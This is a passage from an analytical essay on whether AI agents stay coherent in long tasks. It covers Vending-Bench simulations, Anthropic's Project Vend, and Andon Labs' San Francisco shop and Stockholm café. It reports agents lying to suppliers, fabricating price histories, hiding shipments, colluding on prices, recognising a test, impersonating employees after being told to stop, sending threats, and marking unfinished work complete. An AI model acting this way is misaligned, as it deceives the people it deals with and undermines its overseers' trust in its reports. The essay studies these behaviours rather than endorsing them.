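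Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the problem, then began describing its actions in ordinary sentences instead of the format that operates its tools. It wrote that it would advance to the next day, but nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed him daily threats of legal action, shortening the notice period from 30 days to one second and raising its demand to $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

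Recovery was possible but slow. An agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, after a long stretch of writing about itself as a character in a story, it worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after it had tried to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

These runs support one part of the evidential argument, that agents fail to notice and correct their own errors. The agents had the tools, the money and the time to fix the problem. But many of the failures started from the same ambiguous email, so they are less independent than they look. If the email had said "after 3 p.m.", many of these runs might have gone well with the same models. In Zhao's terms, the failures were partly due to the task. A designer can fix one ambiguous email, but a real business keeps producing new problems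 like it. The agents' reaction seems hardest to excuse, because a person might easily go to the storeroom too early, but very few would then write to the FBI.

### Whether memory was to blame

The most obvious explanation for the breakdowns is that the agents forgot what they were doing or were confused by the growing history. Backlund and Petersson tested this in two ways and concluded that memory limits were not the cause, but their evidence does not fully support this.

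First, the researchers changed how much history the agent could see. They ran GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory. The agents with more memory did worse. This is evidence against the idea that the agents failed because they could see too little, and it fits the finding that models use information less well as the text grows. But the experiment covers only one weak model, with five runs at each setting. It doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose best run depended on careful records, would have done better with more memory.

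If a longer history were the whole explanation, agents should stop selling while their memory was still filling up. Claude's memory was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

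The low correlation between when a model's memory filled and when it stopped selling depends almost entirely on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its memory didn't fill until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models rises to 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that its row in the results describes a single run. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that memory was irrelevant. The higher one doesn't prove that memory caused the failures either, because a model that does more work each day both fills its memory and runs out of messages in fewer simulated days.

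Another problem is that comparing the two dates tests only one kind of memory failure. Once the memory was full, the software dropped the oldest messages to make room for new ones, so the agent could no longer see its earliest decisions unless it had written them down. Forgetting might therefore lead an agent to stop selling fifty days after its memory fills. The comparison is evidence against confusion from a growing text, since the text had stopped growing, but we can learn little from it about forgetting.

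The agents' use of notes is more informative. Claude wrote a long daily summary in its scratchpad, covering sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of these notes back. Writing them may still have helped, since models often reason better when they write out their thoughts. The person also used the scratchpad, for things like suppliers' addresses and account numbers. GPT-4o mini used its note-taking tools about equally often at all three memory sizes, though an agent that understood its own limits would presumably take more notes when its memory was smaller.

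The delivery mistake itself is the clearest evidence against the memory explanation. In the FBI run, the confirmation email was recent, the helper's error message was more recent, and the agent had a tool for checking storage throughout. It had the information it needed, or could have got it in one step. So for that run at least, I think Backlund and Petersson's conclusion is right, even though their statistics don't establish it.

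Removing the daily fee left GPT-4o mini with no running costs, but surprisingly it did not sell more. It appeared to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. No crisis seems to have set off this loop, and neither forgetting nor panic explains it well.

### A harder test and better scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the original's $500 starting balance, $2 daily fee and vending machine, but each run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or promise one product and send another. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

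Only the money in the bank at the end of the year counts, so filling a storeroom with unsold goods no longer helps. An idle agent also can't keep most of its starting money, because the daily fee would use up $500 in 250 days, and the run ends if the agent then fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. These changes make the new score a better measure of derailment, but scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

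The latest standings come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on a post by Andon Labs. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table adds other scores from Andon Labs' own leaderboard and its September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but omits some models that scored between those listed.

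| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

All of these are solo scores, including the $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. The agents can undercut each other, trade or cooperate, and are scored individually. Competition lowers earnings. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 over four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so anyone mixing the two sets of figures would see a decline that has nothing to do with the model.

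The best agents now also run the business steadily. According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, whereas every model's tool use fell over time in the original test. The spread of published results also suggests steadiness. Astra scored $15,514.70 ± $1,074 over five runs. If the second number is a standard error, no run can have ended below about $11,200. If it is a standard deviation, the worst run was closer still to the average. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with about a fifth of its average. Opus 5 scored within ± $2,094, and if that is a standard error, one run could have ended as low as $2,800, so I wouldn't extend the claim of steadiness to every model near the top.

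The improvement since 2025 matters to anyone who cites the vending machine as proof that language models can't stay coherent. In 2025, every model had runs that broke down. By September 2026, at least one model had completed five simulated years, each with thousands of steps and with suppliers that tried to cheat it, without anything like the FBI episode. Better notes and reminders in the harness may explain part of the improvement, but they can't explain the differences among models that used the same ones, such as Grok 4.3, which ended the simulated year with $35, and Grok 4.7, which ended it with $10,537.

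A critic could still put the improvement down to practice on similar simulations, in line with Sutskever's suspicion about published tests.

### How far the scores are from good play

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about 26% of that. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the best scores over time, which rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the leading model would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

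The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a human player's score. Many capable adults would earn much less. The only person who played the first version lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and we don't know how a group of ordinary people would do over a full simulated year. So the gap to $63,000 shows that the models play badly compared with a good strategy, but not that they play worse than most people.

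The gap also probably doesn't come from a difference in coherence. An agent could keep perfect records, restock every morning and remember every supplier, and still earn a quarter of the possible profit because it paid too much for its soft drinks. Andon Labs says the other quality the top models share is buying at good prices, which agents do by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

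Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, earned less than Opus 4.6. A difference in how the models do business seems a more likely explanation than a decline in coherence, and there is direct evidence of such a difference for Fable 5.2.

新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation as a test and recalled the published paper, including that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model thought it was a set-up. It treated customer complaints as exam questions and suspected that the companies it dealt with weren't real. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than it needed to. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. The model's memory was also weak.

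Most of Fable 5.2's suspicions were correct. It was in a test, its suppliers were simulated, and under the published rules suppliers do cheat and go bankrupt. It understood its situation more accurately than a model that took everything at face value, and accuracy is part of long-run coherence. Yet that accuracy was part of why it earned less. 新智元 asks whether the score of a model that recognises the exam measures its skill or its guesses about the examiner. At least in this case, it seems to measure some of both.

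### What lying is worth

Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year will count. Agents can do well by being dishonest, and several do. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes the ordinary mistakes about prices that models often make.

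In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soft drink, and the supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Thirteen steps later, Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. At sales of 20 soft drinks a day, the 35 cents saved on each would add $2,555 to the balance over a year, which is more than the difference in balance between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its price history.

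GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, kept goods nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, and it refused most refunds. In the Arena, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, although it was willing to lie to suppliers.

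Deception isn't necessary for a high score. Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it still earned more than any model that did. But two agents that are equally good at keeping track of their stock and plans can end the year thousands of dollars apart because one invents quotes. Ranking models by profit therefore doesn't reliably rank them by coherence, though a balance near zero is fairly good evidence that something went badly wrong.

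Lying also requires some coherence. Grok wrote down a policy on duplicate shipments that it meant to follow over many months. The policy is alarming as evidence about the model's character, but it counts in favour of its long-run coherence.

Newer simulations try to separate these qualities. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and the 2026 calendar year to run up to four shops on a simulated Chinese online marketplace. It scores final profit and six abilities: negotiation, avoiding fraud, staying solvent, efficiency, carrying out operations, and learning over a long period. A critic couldn't fairly call an agent incoherent if it scored poorly on negotiation but well on solvency and operations. *AutoVend* (2026), in which agents run vending machines at several sites, also argues that the final result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It measures how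 performance changes over time and as the business grows, which should make it easier to tell a slow decline from a business that was badly run from the start.

### Startups and online shops

Vending-Bench is a narrow basis for conclusions about running a business, and researchers have since built other kinds of simulations. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated startup for a year with $200,000. The agent manages employees and chooses which contracts to accept. It can't see everything that matters, some clients act in bad faith, and the payroll keeps growing, so a poor early decision becomes more expensive later. Only three of the twelve models, each run three times, consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, $1.27 million, and GLM-5, a Chinese model, reached $1.21 million at about an eleventh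 of the computing cost.

One failure that He and colleagues report is over-parallelization, or running too many jobs at once. An agent could do this while remembering every contract and deadline. It would then be misjudging how much its staff could handle, which is a different weakness from losing track, though the company fails either way. Over-parallelization resembles the ordinary mistakes of human founders more than the FBI run does.

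*MerchantBench* (2026) is closer in purpose to Vending-Bench, since its stated aim is to test long-term coherence. The agent runs one online shop for 365 simulated days. The simulation follows individual orders and draws on 98,843 real product records. This scale should make it harder for a model to profit from having read about the sales formula, as Fable 5.2 could have done. YC-Bench instead focuses on fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to take a contract that will occupy staff for weeks.

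Both simulate a year, as does Vending-Bench 2, but a run of YC-Bench takes hundreds of turns and a run of Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages. The simulated calendar affects how long the agent has to wait for the consequences of its decisions. It doesn't measure how many chances the agent has to make a mistake, or how long a person would need to do the same work. A claim that a model "ran a company for a year" in a simulation therefore isn't comparable to a time horizon of a few hours.

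The worst result for current models comes from *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which an agent runs a simulated startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agent writes Python code to control prices, marketing, budgets and other parts of the business. Three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ended their best runs with more cash than they started with. Every model did worse than a baseline program that followed fixed rules.

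A program of that kind never forgets its plan, panics or sends threatening emails, because it can only apply its rules. It is completely coherent, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. So high profits in a simulated company, including high vending-machine scores, are weak evidence of general intelligence.

The result is harder to use against the models. They may have lost to the program because they couldn't carry out a sensible plan consistently for 500 days, which would support the critics. Or the program's rules may have contained knowledge about the simulated market that the models had to discover for themselves, giving the program an advantage. A researcher could test this by giving a model the rules in writing at the start. If the model followed them to the end and matched the program, its earlier problem was finding a good strategy. The problem was coherence if the model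 abandoned the rules without a good reason.

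## What happened when models ran real shops

Since 2025 Andon Labs, the company that built Vending-Bench, has also put agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Unlike simulated customers, real customers can forge a letter from the board or spend an afternoon talking the agent into a discount.

An AI agent running a real shop can lose money for reasons that have little to do with long-run coherence. An agent loses coherence when it forgets a rule it made or treats an event that never happened as fact. An agent that lets customers talk it into giving away the stock is gullible, and one that charges twice the usual price for a book has poor commercial judgement. Plenty of people are gullible or bad at pricing, and an agent can be both while keeping its goal, plan and facts straight. Only the losses of coherence bear directly on the argument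 about general intelligence.

### The fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month that spring in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk on Slack to its customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

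The shop lost money, and the agent running it made several errors of judgement. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free. After a joke request for a tungsten cube made metal cubes popular, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, which is closer to gullibility than poor judgement.

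One exchange about discounts is harder to classify. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, since Anthropic says memory was a substantial problem in this phase. Or it may have remembered and given in, as a human shopkeeper might.

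Other failures were plainly losses of coherence. For a time the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

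This resembles the simulated run in which an agent reported a $2 fee to the FBI. In both cases the agent held a false belief about deliveries or restocking, rejected the correction and appealed to an authority. So at least one kind of breakdown seen in simulation also occurred in a real business. The office agent recovered much faster. It noticed that the date was April Fool's Day, and its notes then recorded a meeting with the security team at which it learned that someone had made it believe it was human as a joke. That meeting never took place, so the agent's account of events was still false when its behaviour returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

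### Newer models and stricter procedures

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and had used six models to run them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 but no meaningful profit for any agent, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. The evidential version of the argument predicts that pattern, though in most of the company's examples the agent was too eager to please.

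An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold $50 credits for $1 each. A customer ordered 1,000 of them, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill out of the credits he was buying. It also agreed to sell somebody a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When asked whether the sale was viable, the agent warned Andon Labs that it faced costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40. In the same warning, it listed the customer's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although he had paid in credits. Counting that payment as cash was a failure to keep track of the facts, while the rest of the episode was mostly bad judgement.

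Andon Labs found that a one-sentence reminder of the profit goal could bring an agent back into line, but a person had to notice the drift first. The goal was presumably in the agent's instructions all along, so the agent still had the text but had stopped acting on it.

Agents could also make each other behave worse. In one office, customers asked for refunds, which people had to process by hand, and Andon Labs responded slowly. The supervising agent wrote repeated messages about its "empire" and a "nuclear" payment crisis, and created many pointless notes and tasks. Andon Labs says that agents pushed each other towards more extreme language over time, and that in the worst cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. Agents in the early simulations had behaved similarly.

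Anthropic described a second phase of its own experiment that December, in a post also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Weekly losses became rare, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London.

Engineers had changed much more than the model. The agent now had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a web browser, and a tool for setting reminders. It could always see what it had paid for each item, so it no longer had to remember or look up the cost. Its instructions also told it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. Anthropic counts this instruction among the most effective changes and compares such procedures to an institution's memory. The checks raised the agent's prices and lengthened its promised delivery times, but made both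 more realistic.

A supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Sometimes the two agents chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, a weakness that also limits voting among copies of a model. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour Cash.

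We can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from better models. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, were also getting tired of pressing for bargains. To separate the causes, someone would have to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. The agent in the Happy Hour episode already used Sonnet 4, which suggests that a newer model wasn't enough. Much of the gain probably came from procedures that people wrote after watching the agent fail.

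Most of the remaining failures were not losses of coherence. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids, but few human shopkeepers would know that. After reports of shoplifting, the agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When staff were choosing a name for the supervising agent, somebody claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion. The agent was too trusting in believing him, but it also lost track of what the vote was about and announced that the colleague was the actual chief executive.

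### The Wall Street Journal's machine

The newspaper's newsroom hosted a machine for three weeks, starting in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern stocked the shelves and recorded their contents by hand because the machine had no sensors. The Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted her article about it.

The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a day when everything was free. Another told it that charging for goods broke a company rule he had made up, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the agent was more than $1,000 in debt. According to AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending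 Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025), it spent more than twice its budget.

After a week Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge. The new version refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet past produced forged company papers and board minutes suspending Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. The agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again.

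Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals and rules more easily because its context window had filled up. If so, its apparent gullibility was partly a loss of coherence. The timing fits, since the agent was strict when its context was short. But few people were pressing it then, and neither company reports trying the forged minutes on a newly started agent, which would have helped settle the question. Misplaced trust seems the simpler explanation for the second collapse. A human shopkeeper might also believe such a forgery, though most would call the owner before giving away the stock.

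The agent running the Journal's machine also made at least one clearly false claim. Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that the agent said it had left there for her.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in the Cow Hollow district on 1 April 2026. According to the news site Observer, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna's task was to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff after about 20 short video interviews, which it held with its camera off. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it also monitors Luna with software that alerts staff when the agent breaks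 its rules.

In May Luna estimated monthly costs at roughly $14,300 and monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), in the German trade publication etailment, reports lower revenue over five months, about $20,000 in total or $4,000 a month, with a little over $60,000 of the budget left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for use of the model.

The shop has probably lost more than the missing $40,000. Five months of rent comes to $37,500, and the cost of the model brings the total to $57,500. If the shop's revenue went back into the budget, Luna spent about $60,000, which leaves about $2,500 for stock and wages. That can't have been enough, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the costs separately.

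The failure that matters most for the argument involved an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, then lost track of it for months. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The online publication Pirate Wires confirmed the dismissal with another worker at the shop.

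*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory". This sounds like a fault in the harness, but Luna found the policy when asked to look for it. The record was available, and for months nothing prompted the agent to consult it. The Vending-Bench agents made the same mistake when they wrote notes and never read them, or failed to check whether a delivery had arrived. A human manager who had forgotten the handbook would probably have wondered by the tenth late opening whether the shop had a rule about it.

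Forgetting doesn't fully explain Luna's leniency, though. A manager doesn't need a written policy to know that a shop can't sell anything while it's closed, and Stan reports that Luna had already given the worker warnings and extra training. But etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without any warning, perhaps because it counts different incidents. In July, when Luna ran on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". The same leniency in a different model suggests that training to be agreeable played a part, and that the attendance problem was only partly a loss of coherence.

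The change of model also affects what it means to say that Luna forgot, because a new model's only information about the previous model's decisions is in the saved records.

Other problems at the shop had more to do with business sense. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. After the dismissal, it recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview. In April, the local news site SFist ran a headline saying that Luna couldn't stop ordering candles. An agent might do that because it has forgotten the last order or because it expects candles to sell, and only its logs could show which.

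Luna also made things up. According to Moneywise, it told an NBC interviewer why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to admit that the shop sold no tea. Luna caught this error itself, which the early vending agents rarely did. The error is still a reason for caution about *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog in which Luna says that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input.

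### A café in Stockholm

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Its AI agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and gave instructions to human baristas over Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, credits Mona with arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff, getting a permit for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. Few people would do all that without losing track of something, so Mona managed a long project reasonably well before the café had a regular routine.

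The daily routine went worse. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report, put sales at a little over $5,700 by May, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained most of the spending.

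Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window. Once an old order dropped out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This is the sort of failure critics have in mind, and it could explain the duplicate orders and perhaps the gloves, but not the strangest purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept going bad. Both mistakes came from poor practical knowledge, so an agent with a perfect memory could have made them too.

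Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person sooner. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the company told Mona to stop, and that Mona then did the same thing under another employee's name. Mona may have lost the instruction, or may have taken it to cover only the first name. The second would be worrying for other reasons, but it wouldn't be a loss of coherence.

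The café was still losing money in November. Camille Tuutti reports in Nextgov that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in (*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026). By then Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14. During the summer, after unsold pastries went to waste, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food, which left a wrapped chocolate ball as the only thing to eat. One of the baristas said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found no food and left.

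Mona kept to this decision for months, through a change of season and apparently a change of model, so in one sense it was more consistent than Luna. But it lost track of why it was avoiding waste, which was to make a profit. That could count as drift, because a subsidiary aim replaced the assigned one. It could also be an ordinary business mistake, made worse because an agent that sees sales figures can't directly see the customers who leave without buying anything.

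### What the simulations predicted

The comparison with Vending-Bench is rough, because the shops used different models from those at the top of its ranking. Early agents in real shops broke down in the same sort of ways as early simulated ones, including inventing events and appealing to the authorities. In 2026 the best simulated agents run steadily for the whole simulated year. Nobody seems to have reported anything like the blue blazer incident at Andon Market or the café. The lapses there were milder, such as a forgotten handbook or a missed bread order. The simulations seem to have been a fair guide to how the breakdowns would change.

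Simulation results were a poor guide to profit in a real shop. In the simulation, customers come as long as the prices and the range of goods are reasonable. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the news site SFGate found no customers when it visited Andon Market in September, a problem that good record-keeping can't fix. The etailment article adds that more ruthless models made more money in Andon Labs' tests, so the kindness that the shop's workers appreciated may reduce profit.

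Andon Labs also has a stake in how people see these experiments. It gains publicity from each odd story, and in September it announced that it was opening its platform to others. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool and concedes that reporting on it helps the company. The founders say they want to expose the weaknesses of AI agents before other businesses rely on them, but Axel Backlund told Observer that dwelling on failures hides how capable the agents are. The company therefore has reasons both to publicize failures and to play them down. Because odd stories bring publicity, the public is likely to hear about the exploding eggs and not the hundreds of sensible orders, so readers can't tell from the news how often the agents lose coherence. The financial results are harder to report selectively, and journalists who visited the shop and the café, or ran a machine themselves, broadly confirmed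 them.

No person has run a matching shop for comparison. Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs with Backlund, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner, which is plausible but still a guess. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models, but that compares models only with each other. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first year, and a tenant paying $7,500 a month in rent would have to sell $15,000 of goods a month to cover the rent alone if half of each sale were profit. A useful control would be a person with Luna's lease and budget who could reach the shop only through cameras, email and chat. If that person lost as much money but remembered the handbook, Luna's financial loss would be weak evidence of lost coherence, and the forgotten handbook would be stronger evidence.

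## Whether notes, checks and teams of agents can supply coherence in long projects

Programmers who use agents on long projects try to prevent lapses like Luna's forgotten attendance policy with a harness that makes the agent read its notes at the start of every session and test its work before it stops. Such harnesses have kept agents working on one piece of software for a week or more. Those projects are the best evidence that tools outside the model can make up for its loss of coherence, but most of them had ready-made tests of success, which a shop or a conference lacks.

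### How a harness carries a project across sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent's separate sessions to shifts of engineers who each arrive remembering nothing of the previous one. A summary of the post describes several early failures. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving broken code and no explanation. Agents in later sessions saw the existing work and wrongly concluded that the project was finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked.

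A typical remedy works like this:

1. The first session prepares the project. In Anthropic's version, according to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, it writes a setup script and a progress file, and makes a first "commit", a saved snapshot of the code that later sessions can return to.
2. A person or a planning agent divides the project into a list of small tasks.
3. Each new session starts with an empty window, reads the progress file and the list, and picks one task.
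4. The agent does the task and runs automatic tests on the result.
5. If the tests pass, it saves a new snapshot, updates the progress file and stops. The harness then starts another session at step 3.

Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a working version of this pattern in an evening with a short script and one data file, and that most of what Google and Anthropic sell makes it recoverable and secure. For example, Anthropic keeps its event log outside the harness, so a new copy of the harness can resume from the last recorded event after a crash.

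For the flood conference, the agent might record in its progress file that the hall holds 120 people, and an automatic test could compare that figure with the number of tickets sold. The agent would then discover the overbooking the same day. The drift towards insurance economics is harder to test for. Unless someone had set a minimum number of engineers in advance, somebody would have to read the programme and judge it.

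Engineers often give that judgement to a separate agent. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of an Anthropic post from March 2026, reports that agents grade their own work too generously. Anthropic therefore used one agent to plan, another to build and a third to evaluate. The evaluator operated the finished program instead of only reading its code, according to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* describes two results, a program for making retro video games built in six hours and a music-production program built in four.

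### Three large software projects

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, published an account of an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. A single agent had already failed at the task, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

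Cursor's first team of agents also did badly. All the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, using a "lock" to stop two agents from taking the same one. Some failed to release their locks, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. When Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler method, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing without getting better. The arrangement that worked divided the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without considering the whole. A judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin says the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

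The browser worked but had visible faults. In a post reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Simon Willison found a garbled tab name and a Google homepage with badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon floating near one of them.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Working without internet access, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

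The project lasted two weeks, but no agent had to stay coherent for that long, because the work was spread over nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents had run without a break, the average session would have lasted less than three hours.

The compiler can't produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it calls GCC, an established compiler, for that stage. Even with every optimisation on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's defects, but new features and repairs often broke what already worked. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, known for the Swift programming language and several compilers, was generally impressed by the code. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI does the implementation.

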